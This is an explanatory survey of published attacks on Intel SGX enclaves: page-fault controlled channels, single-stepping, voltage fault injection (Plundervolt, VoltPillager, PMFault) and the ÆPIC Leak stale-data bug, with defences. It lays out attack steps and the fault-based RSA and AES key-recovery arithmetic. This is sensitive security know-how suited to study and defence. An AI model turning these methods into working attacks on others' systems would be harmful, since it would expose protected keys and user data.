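# Controlled-channel, fault injection and architectural bug attacks on Intel SGX

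## What an SGX enclave protects, and how page faults reveal its secrets

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a set of processor instructions that lets a program run part of its code inside an enclave, a region of the program's memory that the processor isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Intel introduced it with its Skylake processors in 2015. One important use is protecting data on machines that someone else runs. A hospital, for example, could process patient records on a rented cloud server without trusting the cloud company's software or staff. Between 2015 and 2022, researchers broke that isolation by watching an enclave's page faults, by lowering the processor's voltage until it miscalculated, and by reading stale data through a design bug. These attacks differ from transient-execution attacks such as Spectre and Foreshadow, which leak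 data through instructions that the processor runs and then discards.

### Enclaves, attestation and the threat model

An enclave occupies part of the address space of an ordinary process. The processor keeps the enclave's contents in a reserved area of memory, encrypts them whenever they leave the chip, and checks on their return that nobody has altered them or substituted an older copy. Later server processors offer a weaker version of this protection. If the operating system tries to read the reserved area, it gets a meaningless constant, and the processor ignores its attempts to write there.

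A program enters an enclave through a special instruction that jumps to a fixed entry point, so outside code cannot start execution halfway through a routine. A second instruction leaves the enclave. Interrupts and errors also force an exit, in which the processor saves the enclave's registers inside the enclave, fills the visible registers with dummy values and hands control to the operating system. Van Bulck, Weichbrodt and colleagues explain in *Telling Your Secrets Without Page Faults* (2017) that enclave code cannot detect these forced exits in the original design, and that execution continues only when untrusted software outside the enclave issues a resume instruction.

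Enclave memory does not survive a restart. To keep data longer, the enclave encrypts it with a sealing key that the processor derives internally, and the operating system then stores the encrypted data on disk.

Remote attestation lets a distant user verify that the expected code is running in a genuine enclave on an up-to-date processor. While the operating system loads an enclave, the processor computes a hash of the enclave's initial code and data. The machine then signs a statement containing that hash with an attestation key, and the user checks the statement. Anyone who steals an attestation key can sign such statements for a fake enclave, so later attackers targeted these keys.

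The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For an enclave, that means the processor, its microcode (updatable low-level code that implements complex instructions) and the enclave's own program. When someone finds a flaw in the processor, Intel carries out a TCB recovery, in which it patches SGX, issues new keys, and lets attestation reveal which machines still lack the patch.

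SGX's threat model (the attackers it must resist and the powers they have) is severe. The attacker controls the operating system and the hypervisor (the layer that runs virtual machines), chooses which processor core the enclave uses, can interrupt it at will and can rewrite every part of the application outside the enclave. Van Bulck and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the application's source code. Such an attacker can always refuse to run the enclave, and SGX is designed to protect secrecy and integrity but not availability.

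### The page-fault channel

Programs use virtual addresses, and the operating system keeps page tables that map these to physical addresses. Each 4,096-byte page has an entry in the tables, with bits that allow or forbid access. When a program touches a page it cannot currently access, the processor raises a page fault, which stops the program and calls the operating system. The operating system normally makes the page available and lets the program continue.

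SGX leaves the page tables under the control of the operating system, which needs them to share limited memory among programs. To prevent abuse, such as swapping two of an enclave's pages, the processor adds its own check, and a memory access succeeds only if both the page tables and this check permit it. The operating system therefore cannot use the page tables to read or rearrange an enclave's memory, but it can still forbid access to a page and wait for the page fault that occurs when the enclave touches it.

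In *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (2015), Xu, Cui and Peinado turned this power into a side channel, a leak through the observable behaviour of a computation. They called it a controlled channel because the operating system creates it through its control of the machine. An ordinary side-channel attacker has to deal with noise from everything else on the computer, usually by averaging over many runs with the same secret. A page fault carries no noise, so one run can be enough.

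Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a function that prints a welcome message. It takes a user's gender as its secret input and calls one function for men and another for women. Suppose the two functions lie on different pages. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker studies a copy of the program offline and notes which pages hold the two functions.
2. The operating system forbids access to both pages before the enclave runs.
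3. The enclave calls one of the functions and causes a page fault. The operating system records which page it was.
4. The operating system restores access to that page so that the enclave can continue, and forbids the page it had opened before. Without this last step, a second visit to the earlier page would leave no record.
5. Afterwards the attacker compares the recorded trace with the offline analysis and reads off the secret.

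The enclave returns the correct welcome message throughout the attack. Remote attestation doesn't detect the attack either, because the signed statement covers the enclave and the processor but not the operating system.

SGX hides part of the faulting address from the operating system. When an enclave faults, the processor sets the lowest 12 bits of the address to zero before passing it on. Those bits give the position within a 4,096-byte page, so the operating system sees only which page the enclave tried to access. Many functions can share a page, so a single fault often doesn't identify the function.

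The order of the faults resolves most of the ambiguity. If the function for men shares its page with an unrelated date-formatting routine, a fault on that page could come from either. A fault on the welcome-message function's page immediately before it suggests the greeting. To find such sequences automatically, Xu and colleagues run the program without protection and record the full addresses p₁, p₂, p₃, ... and the page numbers q₁, q₂, q₃, ... that an attacker would see. For each point where the address equals the target function f, they search for the smallest k such that every occurrence of the last k page numbers in the traces ends at f. Usually one sequence of two or three faults was enough. If both greetings were on the same page, their common caller would produce the same sequence for each, and the attacker would have to distinguish them by the pages they access next.

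To save time, the attacker watches only the pages that matter, but this introduces a new source of error. If the attacker doesn't watch page B, the sequence A, B, C looks like A, C. To fix this, the attacker searches the reduced traces for such false matches and adds the missing pages to the watch list.

### What the attack recovered

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on two research systems that protected existing applications from the operating system. Haven placed Windows programs in SGX enclaves, while InkTag protected Linux programs with a trusted hypervisor. The Haven tests ran on a desktop with an Intel i5-4440, a Haswell processor without SGX hardware. They therefore show that the design leaks, but give little evidence of how fast the attack would run against a real enclave.

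The first target was FreeType, a library that draws text. It executes a different series of commands to draw each character, and the researchers selected a set of code pages on which the number of faults uniquely identified each one. They had it render *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in Times New Roman, a file of 213,087 bytes and 39,719 words. The attack recovered the text without error in all ten runs, on both Haven and InkTag.

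The spell checker Hunspell leaked the text it checked through its data accesses. It loads a dictionary into a table, then looks up each word of a document there. Loading a word and looking it up access the same pages in the same order, so an attacker who watches the dictionary load learns a pattern for every word. At most ten words share the same pattern. On the same book, the faults alone identified 63.8% of words exactly on Haven and 68.4% on InkTag. A commercial language model then used context to choose among the remaining candidates, which raised exact recovery to 88.8% and 90.0%. A further 7% of words lost only a prefix or suffix. Most of the errors leave the meaning clear, although "winged fairies of Grimm" was recovered as "wine fairy of grill".

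The third library, libjpeg, decodes pictures in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and takes a shortcut wherever a row or column of a block is uniform. The shortcut accesses memory less often, so the number of faults indicates how much detail a block contains. By drawing one pixel per block, the researchers recovered outlines of 18 test images. The quality varied, but the main features were easy to recognise in most of them.

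These page faults slow the program down. FreeType took 3.74 times as long on Haven (19.3 seconds instead of 5.16) and 32.1 times as long on InkTag, where every change to a page table required a separate call to the hypervisor. Xu and colleagues argue that such delays could pass for the usual variation in performance on a busy cloud, since real applications draw a screenful of text at a time, and 5 KB of text took only 0.52 seconds on Haven. This is plausible for text but less so for images, because the larger of the two they timed took almost 17 seconds to decode on Haven instead of 0.08, about 210 times as long. The attacker can, however, stop whenever the delay becomes conspicuous and keep what the trace has already revealed.

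### Defences and their costs

The most thorough defence is to write code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. The welcome-message program could call both functions every time and discard one result, so that the trace is the same for every user. Cryptographers already write code this way for small, well-defined secrets such as keys. It is harder for a picture or a document, because the sensitive data pass through much of the program, and even finding all the places that handle them may take an exhaustive analysis. Shinde and colleagues automated the work with a compiler in 2016, but Van Bulck and colleagues describe the resulting slowdown as unacceptable unless developers help to optimise the code. Intel advises fitting sensitive code and data within a single page, but *The Heisenberg Defense* (2017) calls this very hard to enforce in practice. Rewriting also removes the main attraction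 of systems like Haven, which was to protect existing software unmodified.

With self-paging, the protected program manages its own pages, and the operating system decides only how much memory the program gets. For SGX this would require new hardware, substantial changes to operating systems and extra code in every enclave. Xu and colleagues also suggest the smaller step of forbidding the operating system to page out an application's executable pages, which would have stopped all their attacks. On SGX, though, locking a page in memory is not enough. Van Bulck and colleagues point out, about a similar proposal, that the operating system can leave the page where it is and edit its page-table entry to forbid access.

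Software could try to detect an attack by watching for frequent faults or slow execution, but ordinary paging also causes faults, and machines slow down for other reasons. T-SGX, a defence from 2017, wrapped enclave code in hardware transactions, which roll back a block of code when something interrupts it. Faults then went to a handler inside the enclave instead of to the operating system. Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues (2023), in *AEX-Notify*, judge this approach highly prone to false positives, and it depends on a processor feature that Intel has since deprecated.

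Intel's developer guide, as quoted by Constable and colleagues, states that SGX "is not designed to handle side channel attacks or reverse engineering" and leaves it to developers to build enclaves that resist them. This policy suits the small security programs for which Intel first designed SGX, and Xu and colleagues accept that developers of such programs can be expected to deal with side channels themselves. It is little help to customers who move large existing applications into enclaves. Constable and colleagues concede that the necessary programming discipline is difficult to apply at scale and has not spread far beyond cryptography.

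### Attacks without faults, one instruction at a time

Van Bulck and colleagues showed on a Skylake laptop with SGX that an enclave's memory accesses leak even when page faults are hidden. Whenever the processor uses a page-table entry, it sets an "accessed" bit there, and on the first write it sets a "dirty" bit. Operating systems use these bits to decide which pages to move out of memory. The processor also sets them for enclaves, so a hostile operating system can clear the bits, let the enclave run and then check them. Concealing the bits would not close the channel, because the entries are in ordinary memory. An attacker can flush an entry from the processor's cache and later measure whether the enclave's activity has brought it back. Eight entries share a cache line, so this method reveals only which 32 KB block the enclave accessed, not which page.

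Repeated visits to a page were hard to detect, because after the first visit the processor caches the translation in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) and doesn't need to consult the page table again. The researchers therefore ran a spy program on another core to interrupt the enclave each time the program detected an access to a chosen page. Each interruption forces the enclave to exit, which clears its translations from the TLB, so the next visit shows up in the page table again.

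They attacked the EdDSA signature scheme in Libgcrypt, a widely used cryptographic library. Each signature depends on a secret one-time number r, which they call the session key, and contains the value S = r + h·d, where d is the signer's long-term private key and h is a hash that anyone can compute. Anyone who learns r can calculate d = (S − r)/h (the arithmetic is modular). The library processed r bit by bit and called an extra function whenever a bit was 1, the same kind of leak as in the welcome-message example. From a single run, they recovered all 512 bits of r using the accessed bits and 485 using the cache-timing method.

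T-SGX would not have detected these attacks, because it tolerates up to ten consecutive interruptions of each block of code. But the attacks interrupted the enclave between 40,000 and 130,000 times, and Van Bulck and colleagues admit that a better detector could flag this. They also cite concurrent research that removed the need for interruptions by emptying the TLB from a second thread on the same core.

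*High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems* (Hähnel, Cui and Peinado, 2017) combined timer interrupts with cache misses and extracted images from libjpeg with two orders of magnitude more information than the page-fault attack had. In the same year, Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx released SGX-Step, an open-source tool that interrupts an enclave after every instruction. With it, an attacker can count the instructions between two page accesses and thereby distinguish two branches on the same page whose lengths differ by one instruction.

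SGX-Step achieves this precision even though the timer is coarse and a simple instruction can take less than one processor cycle. Constable and colleagues traced the precision to the accessed bit, which SGX-Step clears before it resumes the enclave. This forces the processor to run a slow microcode routine during the first instruction. On an Intel Ice Lake processor, the page-table lookup then took about 666 cycles on average instead of 27, long enough for the timer interrupt to arrive during the lookup. If the interrupt arrives too early, the bit is still clear, and the attacker knows to discard that attempt.

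### AEX-Notify and the leaks that remain

Constable and colleagues designed AEX-Notify to stop this kind of single-stepping, and Intel added it to SGX. Intel's *Asynchronous Enclave Exit Notify and the EDECCSSA User Leaf Function* describes it as an extension that notifies an enclave after a forced exit. The enclave can then run its own handler before the interrupted program continues. The handler works out which memory the next instruction needs, loads it into the processor's caches, and sometimes adds a short random delay. The next instruction then finishes so quickly that a timer interrupt rarely arrives while it is running.

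In tests that favoured the attacker, at most 22% of attempts stepped exactly one instruction. At that rate, an attacker would get ten correct steps in a row about once in 3.8 million tries (0.22¹⁰), and the design aims to prevent the attacker from knowing which try succeeded. Resuming an enclave takes 58% longer with the defence, but this amounts to less than 0.4% of total running time if an interrupt arrives every million cycles. The defence deliberately does not block page-level observation, so everything in the 2015 attack still works against an enclave that relies on it.

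*AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025) then bypassed part of the protection. The attack needs hyperthreading, which lets two threads share a core. The attacker runs a spy thread beside the enclave and measures competition for the core's resources. This reveals whether an interrupt hit the handler or the program itself, which AEX-Notify had tried to hide. The attacker still cannot step through the code reliably, but counting interrupts was enough to recover a signing key for ECDSA, another signature scheme, from an enclave that used the wolfSSL library. The attack took 922,933 signatures and less than six hours.

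AEX-Notify does slow attacks considerably. In another test, Dutly and colleagues needed eight hours and about 3.5 million interrupts to extract a six-letter secret. Plain SGX-Step extracts it in under a second with 73 interrupts. Disabling hyperthreading would also make their method much harder, and users can verify that setting through remote attestation, but disabling it slows the whole machine.

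They relied on page faults to find the vulnerable code. TLBlur, a defence from 2025, addresses that step. *The Heisenberg Defense* had proposed loading an enclave's page translations into the TLB at every entry, so that later accesses would leave no mark in the page tables. TLBlur uses the AEX-Notify handler to do this for the most recently used pages, which obscures the sequence of page accesses visible to the operating system.

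The channel also exists in newer designs that protect whole virtual machines. On AMD's SEV, a tool called SEV-Step combines single-stepping with page-fault tracking, according to *TrEEStealer* (2026). *SparSEEty* (2026) explains that in Intel's TDX, a trusted module manages the page tables for private memory, but the host can still make it block a range of addresses, and the virtual machine then faults on its next access there. The TDXRay attack combines this function with a cache side channel to follow the memory accesses of a language model's tokenizer, which splits text into units. According to *OTRO* (2026), the attack reconstructs users' prompts with over 90% similarity while all of the virtual machine's memory remains encrypted.

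## Corrupting enclave computation by lowering the processor's voltage

Watching page faults reveals what an enclave does but doesn't change its results. In 2019, several research groups showed that an attacker can also corrupt those results through fault injection, which makes a chip compute incorrectly by pushing it outside its safe operating conditions. They did this by undervolting, which means lowering the supply voltage below what the processor needs at its clock speed.

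### Why a processor miscalculates at low voltage

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. During each step, signals pass through a chain of transistors, and at the end the processor stores whatever values have arrived. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so if the voltage falls while the clock speed stays the same, some signals arrive too late and the processor stores a wrong bit. A faster clock leaves less time for each step, so it needs a higher voltage.

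Running at a high voltage all the time would waste power, because consumption grows with the frequency f and the square of the voltage V (P ∝ f·V²). Processors therefore lower frequency and voltage together when the load is light, and they give the operating system some control over both.

Circuits with long chains of transistors fail first. A multiplier has a longer chain than an adder, and Murdock, Oswald and colleagues suggest in *Plundervolt* that this is why they could corrupt multiplications but not additions, subtractions or shifts. In *Minefield* (2022), Kogler, Gruss and Schwarz later ran 1,258 instructions and variants on five Intel processors, and only 12 distinct instructions ever failed. Integer multiplication was the most fragile, failing in 92.1% of the cases in which another instruction failed.

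SGX's memory protection does not catch these errors because they occur inside the processor, before the data reaches memory. The processor encrypts and authenticates the wrong result like any other when it writes it to memory. The protection does stop Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, because the processor detects the altered data when it reads it back and halts.

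### Plundervolt

Murdock and colleagues used an undocumented Intel control register that others had already reverse-engineered. Privileged software writes a voltage offset to the register, and a regulator chip on the motherboard then adjusts the supply voltage. Under SGX's threat model, the attacker already has this privilege, so the attack works remotely. The attacker lowers the voltage just before the enclave runs and restores it afterwards.

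The range of usable voltage reductions is narrow, because a small reduction has no effect and a large one crashes the machine. On one Intel i3-7100U at 2 GHz, a reduction of 130 millivolts produced an error within a billion multiplications, and 146 millivolts produced one within half a million. When the researchers tried only 100,000 multiplications, the machine crashed at 161 millivolts before any error appeared. Two chips with the same model number could behave differently, and a cooler chip needed a larger reduction, so an attacker has to calibrate the attack for each machine. Every SGX-capable Core processor the researchers tested was vulnerable.

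In one example, an undervolted processor multiplied 0x2bffc0 by 8 (the prefix 0x marks hexadecimal numbers). It returned 0x5ffe00, or 6,290,944 in decimal, instead of the correct 0x15ffe00, or 23,068,160. The two results differ in a single bit, worth 2²⁴. The same multiplication sometimes failed in other ways, but an attacker could calculate many of the errors in advance.

### From a wrong result to a secret key

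An RSA signature on a number x is y = xᵈ mod n, where d is the private key and n is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who finds p and q can calculate d. Many libraries speed up signing about fourfold by calculating the result modulo p and modulo q separately and then combining the halves. Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that an error in just one half reveals the primes.

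Signing the number 5 with a small key shows why. The key has primes p = 11 and q = 13, modulus n = 143, public exponent e = 7 and private exponent d = 103.

1. Modulo 11, the correct half is 4. Modulo 13, it is 8.
2. The only number from 0 to 142 that leaves these two remainders is 125, so 125 is the correct signature.
3. Suppose a fault changes the first half from 4 to 6. The combined signature is then 138.
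4. Both signatures still leave remainder 8 modulo 13, so their difference must be a multiple of 13. The greatest common divisor gcd(138 − 125, 143) is 13, which is q. Dividing 143 by 13 gives p.

A variant by Lenstra needs only the faulty signature. Raising a correct signature to the power 7 modulo 143 would return the original 5, but raising 138 gives 96. The difference again reveals q, since gcd(96 − 5, 143) = 13. Computing a greatest common divisor is quick even for real keys, whereas factoring n directly is not.

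Murdock and colleagues lowered the voltage while Intel's own cryptographic library ran inside an enclave. Keeping it low throughout produced errors they could not use, presumably because both halves of the computation were corrupted. When they instead restored the voltage after a third of the computation, they recovered a full 2048-bit key from a single faulty output.

They also attacked AES, a cipher that encrypts each block of data in ten rounds when the key is 128 bits long. A wrong bit in the eighth round spreads through the remaining rounds in a known pattern. By comparing a correct and a faulty encryption of the same block, an attacker can rule out almost all keys and search the rest with about 2³² trial encryptions. The attack took a couple of minutes.

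The instructions that derive SGX's sealing and attestation keys also produced wrong keys. A wrong key by itself only makes attestation fail. The researchers left open whether such errors could expose the processor's master secret.

### Memory errors in bug-free code

Programs also multiply when they look something up in a list. To find entry number i, a program multiplies i by the size of an entry and adds the result to the list's starting address. Murdock and colleagues wrote an example enclave that kept a list of approved software authors, with 33 bytes for each. An undervolting error turned the calculated offset into a large negative number, so the enclave looked for the entry outside its own memory. The resulting page fault showed the attacker which page the enclave had tried to read. The attacker put a forged entry there and resumed the enclave, which accepted it.

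The enclave's code had no bugs, but the researchers designed the enclave to suit the attack. The list needed about 530,000 entries for the error to occur reliably, and the enclave disclosed its current position in the list, which an attacker would normally have to find by page-fault tracing or a similar method.

Faulty multiplication can also make a program reserve too little memory. With the faulty product shown earlier, a request for 2,883,520 items of 8 bytes each would get little more than a quarter of the space it needs, and later writes would overwrite neighbouring data. The researchers inserted the observed error into the code by hand for this demonstration. Intel's memory-allocation function already checks most large products by division, which would detect the error.

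### Parallel discoveries and Intel's fix

*V0LTpwn* (Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues, 2019) independently reported the same weakness. The attack corrupts vector instructions, which process several values at once. Intel processors have circuits that detect and sometimes correct hardware errors, but wrong bits escape detection in a narrow band of voltages just above the point where the system becomes unstable. In up to 99% of runs, the attack made a test enclave take a branch that should have been unreachable. Some of the errors affected vector versions of simple logical operations such as XOR, so checking only multiplications would not be a complete defence.

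Qiu and colleagues developed a third attack, VoltJockey, having first used undervolting against TrustZone, a comparable protection on Arm processors. Intel treats VoltJockey and Plundervolt as names for one vulnerability, CVE-2019-11157, and knows of no real-world use of it. Intel (2019) rated the vulnerability's severity as high in its advisory of 10 December 2019.

The fix disables the voltage interface through an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. A microcode update then makes remote attestation report whether the interface is off. Intel combined these updates with a TCB recovery because an enclave's old keys might already have leaked.

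Murdock and colleagues had recommended disabling the interface, although they warned that there might be other ways to change the voltage. Restoring a safe voltage whenever an enclave starts would not be enough, because the cores share one supply and software on another core could lower it again. Allowing only safe reductions would be difficult, since the limit depends on the individual chip, its temperature and its age. Intel's fix also removed a feature that many owners used to keep their machines cool. Notebookcheck's *XMG reintroduces BIOS-based undervolting on laptops with Intel Raptor Lake-HX CPUs* reports that one laptop maker restored it after about four years.

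### VoltPillager

On the affected processors, the voltage regulator is a separate chip. The processor sends it commands over a small bus on the motherboard, and the regulator cannot check where they came from. In *VoltPillager*, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020) built a device from a microcontroller board for about $30 and connected it to two of the bus wires. The device sends its own commands to the regulator, so disabling the processor's software interface for voltage control does not stop the attack. On a fully patched Intel machine with that interface disabled, the researchers repeated the RSA attack and recovered the key.

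They also recovered an AES key from an unmodified file-encryption sample in Open Enclave, Microsoft's toolkit for enclave software. The attack needs a correct and a faulty encryption of the same block, but the sample mixes each block with the previous output, so repeating an input normally gives a different result. Because the sample continues this chain from one call to the next, the researchers could choose inputs that cancelled the previous output, and the cipher processed the same block repeatedly until an error occurred. Producing the error took less than 15 seconds, and finding the key took about two minutes on a 16-core processor.

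Direct control of the regulator also makes the timing of faults more precise. In 60 runs of an ordinary multiplication loop outside an enclave, the device caused 53 faults. Three-quarters of them fell within 300 iterations of the median, iteration 14,634. This is still too coarse to target a single instruction, but it helps an attacker confine an error to part of a longer computation, as the RSA attack requires.

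The researchers also found a new type of error. A program kept two equal numbers in memory and repeatedly added one to each, but they sometimes compared as unequal. They attribute this to low voltage briefly delaying a write to memory, so that the next instruction reads the old value. Inside an enclave, the error defeated a check on how much data a program could copy, and the program wrote past the limit. They ran this enclave test with software undervolting on an unpatched laptop. The test shows that undervolting can corrupt more than arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the laptop would still be vulnerable after the fix.

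### The dispute over physical tampering

Chen and colleagues reported VoltPillager to Intel in March 2020. In May, Intel replied that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" was outside the SGX threat model, and that it would not address the issue further. It added that the Plundervolt patches were never meant to stop hardware attacks.

The researchers answered that vendors had told cloud customers something different. Microsoft advertised that SGX protects data in use from "malicious and insider threats". Fortanix, which makes enclave software, said that customers could run applications on a public cloud without having to trust the provider with access to them. Many research systems, including Haven, were built on the same assumption.

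Intel can reasonably decline to defend against physical attacks, which require someone to open each server and attach wires, but this limit is hard to reconcile with some of SGX's purposes. SGX encrypts memory partly to resist people who can tap the memory bus. It was also intended for copy protection on home computers, where the attacker is the owner and can open the case at any time. Under Intel's position, SGX is meant to protect a cloud customer against hackers and remote administrators, but not against a provider willing to tamper with its own machines.

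*PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) showed that an attacker can sometimes reach the voltage regulator without opening the case. Servers contain a management chip that lets administrators control them remotely, even when the main processor is off. On a widely used Supermicro motherboard, this chip could also command the regulator over a second bus. An attacker with full control of the server's operating system could use the chip to undervolt the processor, without the chip's password or any added hardware. Intel's fix doesn't cover this route, and SGX attestation doesn't check the management chip.

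In 253 automated tests over about nine hours, they caused 194 faults, 66 of which revealed an RSA key from an enclave. They could also raise the voltage to 2.84 volts, above the processor's maximum of 1.52, and permanently destroyed two processors this way. Supermicro acknowledged the problem and said that its next generation of boards was not vulnerable. Intel found its own server boards unaffected and did not comment on the consequences for SGX. Intel's 2020 reply doesn't settle this case, because the attack runs entirely in software and the SGX threat model includes software attacks.

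### Proposed defences

Authenticating commands on the processor's voltage bus would stop the simple version of VoltPillager. However, Chen and colleagues point out that the regulator only converts these commands into signals that drive the power transistors, so an attacker with physical access could control the transistors directly or replace the regulator. Authentication on this bus would also not stop PMFault, which used a different one.

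The processor could instead monitor its own voltage and stop when the voltage falls too low. Existing sensors take only about a thousand readings a second, while VoltPillager's voltage drops can last 20 microseconds or less, so the sensors would miss most of them. Smartcards contain faster dedicated sensors, but adding these to a large processor would require a substantial redesign. Of the hardware proposals, voltage monitoring addresses the cause most directly, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker lowered the voltage.

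Software can detect faults by running important instructions twice and comparing the results. Plundervolt's errors were often predictable, so both copies could fail identically and escape detection. However, any single instruction rarely fails, and Chen and colleagues consider two matching errors close together highly unlikely, although they call for further tests. An RSA program can instead check each signature with the public key before releasing it. This blocks the attack described above and adds much less overhead than duplicating the instructions of a whole program.

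Minefield's compiler instead scatters extra multiplications, called traps, through the enclave's code. The traps keep the values in two registers equal, and the enclave can stop if they ever differ. Multiplications fail most easily when the voltage drops, so an attacker who lowers it long enough to corrupt useful work will probably corrupt a trap as well.

Kogler and colleagues report that adding about three traps for every four original instructions stops 99% of known attacks but makes protected enclaves take about two and a half times as long to run. In a test on RSA code at that setting, the traps detected only about 90% of the faults that affected the result. An attacker can restart the enclave after each detection and try again until a fault goes undetected, and SGX gives an enclave no reliable way to count its restarts without help from a trusted remote server. The design also assumes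 that nobody can combine undervolting with single-stepping to hit one chosen instruction, and the researchers' own attempts to do this tended to freeze the machine. *Obelix* (2025), a defence that hides an enclave's behaviour from side channels, could add similar protection against undervolting, but its prototype does not include this protection.

According to Kogler and colleagues, Intel processors from the 11th generation onward again contain their own voltage regulators, which removes the exposed connection that VoltPillager used. The chip still draws its input power from outside, so the regulator would have to withstand tampering with that supply. Intel's *What Is Undervolt Protection and How Does It Affect Overclocking* describes a further safeguard on 12th-generation and later Core processors that, by default, prevents software from lowering the voltage below the level set at startup.

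*Chypnosis* (2025) applies undervolting to FPGAs, which are reprogrammable chips, to prepare a side-channel attack rather than to corrupt a result.

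## ÆPIC Leak: stale data returned by the interrupt controller

*ÆPIC Leak* (Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, 2022) showed that privileged software on some Intel processors could obtain fragments of data that other programs, including enclaves, had recently used. The software did this by reading certain addresses belonging to the advanced programmable interrupt controller (APIC), the component that delivers interrupts to the processor's cores. The attack exploits a design mistake and works while the processor runs normally, unlike undervolting, which makes a sound processor fail.

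### Architectural and transient bugs

A processor's architecture is the behaviour its manual defines for software, such as the value an instruction leaves in a register. The microarchitecture is the hardware that implements this behaviour, including caches and internal buffers, whose contents software should never be able to read directly.

ÆPIC Leak is an architectural bug, so an attacker can execute an ordinary load instruction and receive stale data in the destination register. In a transient-execution attack, the secret never appears in a register the attacker can read, because the processor discards the results. The attacker has to infer the secret from changes the discarded instructions made to the caches, by timing later memory accesses. On their website, Borrello and colleagues compare ÆPIC Leak to an uninitialized memory read in software. For example, a C program that reads a variable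 before giving it a value may get whatever the previous user of that memory left there.

The processors in question already had hardware fixes against Meltdown, Foreshadow and similar transient-execution attacks. Those fixes had no effect on ÆPIC Leak.

Architectural bugs are much older than Spectre. The Pentium's FDIV bug, described in 1995, produced wrong results for certain divisions, and the F00F bug of 1997 let an invalid instruction freeze the machine. Borrello and colleagues put Plundervolt in the same class because the wrong product appears directly in a register. They also list a 2019 flaw that let Intel's integrated graphics read the first eight bytes of a cache line used by an enclave. Their website describes ÆPIC Leak as the first processor bug to disclose sensitive data architecturally, which seems too broad given the 2019 flaw. In the paper, they claim more narrowly that ÆPIC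 Leak was the first to leak stale data from the microarchitecture without a side channel.

### How the researchers found it

Borrello and colleagues sorted known processor bugs using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and looked for categories that had a transient example but no architectural one, such as improper initialization. An earlier attack, CrossTalk, exploited an internal buffer that the processor only partly filled and never cleared, but it needed transient execution to read the stale data.

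An architectural equivalent seemed most likely where the processor moves more data than the program asked for. Somebody would already have noticed such a leak in ordinary memory, so the researchers searched the input/output address space, the range of physical addresses through which software controls devices.

On one thread of a core, the researchers ran a program that constantly read and wrote known values, filling the caches and buffers with them. On the other thread, they read through the input/output addresses page by page and flagged any address that returned one of these values. A scan took three to four hours and sometimes crashed the machine. On every Ice Lake and Alder Lake processor they tested, the scan found known values when reading the registers of the local APIC, the part of the interrupt controller that belongs to each logical core.

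### Where the stale data comes from

In xAPIC, the older of the local APIC's two modes, software controls the APIC through a 4,096-byte page of addresses. Its registers appear there as 4-byte values starting every 16 bytes. The 12 bytes in between have no defined meaning, and Intel's manual tells programmers not to access them. Most processors respond to such an access with all zeros or all ones, or they hang. Vulnerable processors return up to 4 bytes of stale data per read.

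ÆPIC Leak traces the stale data to the superqueue, a buffer that holds cache lines, the 64-byte units in which caches store data, as they move between the second-level cache and the last-level cache. The APIC's replies appear to use the same buffer. A reply overwrites the 4 defined bytes of each 16-byte block and leaves the other 12 unchanged, so reading those 12 bytes returns part of an earlier cache line.

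The superqueue is an inference, because software cannot inspect it. Borrello and colleagues reached it by ruling out other components:

- The leak continued after they emptied the first-level data cache and the buffers next to it.
- Data that stayed in the second-level cache did not leak, and neither did data in the last-level cache that only other cores were using.
- Data that bypassed the caches on its way to main memory did not leak.
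- Data leaked best when it moved repeatedly between the second-level and last-level caches.

Timing measurements also fit this explanation. Reading an undefined address took 437 cycles, compared with 47 for a valid register, and the processor's performance counters indicated that the request had left the core. Intel's *2022.2 IPU* (2022), the security advisory for the bug, mentions only "improper isolation of shared resources" without naming a component.

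The register layout limits what an attacker can read. A 64-byte cache line contains four 16-byte blocks, and an attacker can read 12 bytes of each, or 48 bytes in total. Only every second line leaks. ÆPIC Leak suggests that the processor transfers lines in pairs and that one overwrites the other in the buffer. The attacker therefore gets 48 of every 128 bytes, or 37.5% of a page (1,536 of 4,096 bytes).

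### Bringing chosen data into the buffer

By itself, the bug gives the attacker a random sample of data that recently passed through the core's superqueue. The address of the read determines the position within a cache line, but not which line. Borrello and colleagues developed two techniques to control which line is read.

Enclave Shaking brings data from a chosen page into the superqueue. SGX lets the operating system encrypt enclave pages and move them out to ordinary memory, then bring them back. During these moves, the unencrypted data passes through the caches and therefore the superqueue. An attacker can keep sampling a page by repeatedly moving it out and back, even if the enclave executes no instructions in the meantime.

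Cache Line Freezing selects a line within the page. A program on the core's second thread keeps accessing zero-filled lines at the same position within their pages as the target line. This traffic preserves the stale data instead of overwriting it, as would be expected of ordinary accesses. The researchers hypothesize that the processor marks an all-zero line as zero without writing the zeros into the buffer, so the entry stays in use with its old contents. In support, they found that the technique fails with non-zero lines, and that if only half of each line is zero, only that half of the target leaks. With hyperthreading disabled, the two programs have to take turns on one thread, and the technique works less well.

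Some noise remains even without a side channel, because the values the attacker reads are genuine but may belong to another program. To filter out those values, the researchers sampled the same line position in a different enclave page, discarded values that were about equally common in both samples, and took the most frequent remaining value as the target.

### The keys it recovered

Borrello and colleagues filled a test enclave with random data on a laptop processor, the Core i5-1035G1. Sampling each line 2,000 times, they extracted 334.8 bytes per second with a success rate of 92.2%. With 200 samples per line, the speed rose to 1.76 kilobytes per second, but the error rate roughly doubled to 16%. At these speeds, extracting the readable 37.5% of a single page takes about 0.9 to 4.6 seconds, though SecurityWeek quotes Borrello as saying that the attack "fully dumps" an application's memory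 in less than a second.

A secret in an unreadable part of a page can still leak when the program loads it into a register. Enclave Shaking can also expose some of the registers that the processor saves in enclave memory at each forced exit. By combining it with SGX-Step's single-stepping, the attacker can see part of the register contents after each instruction.

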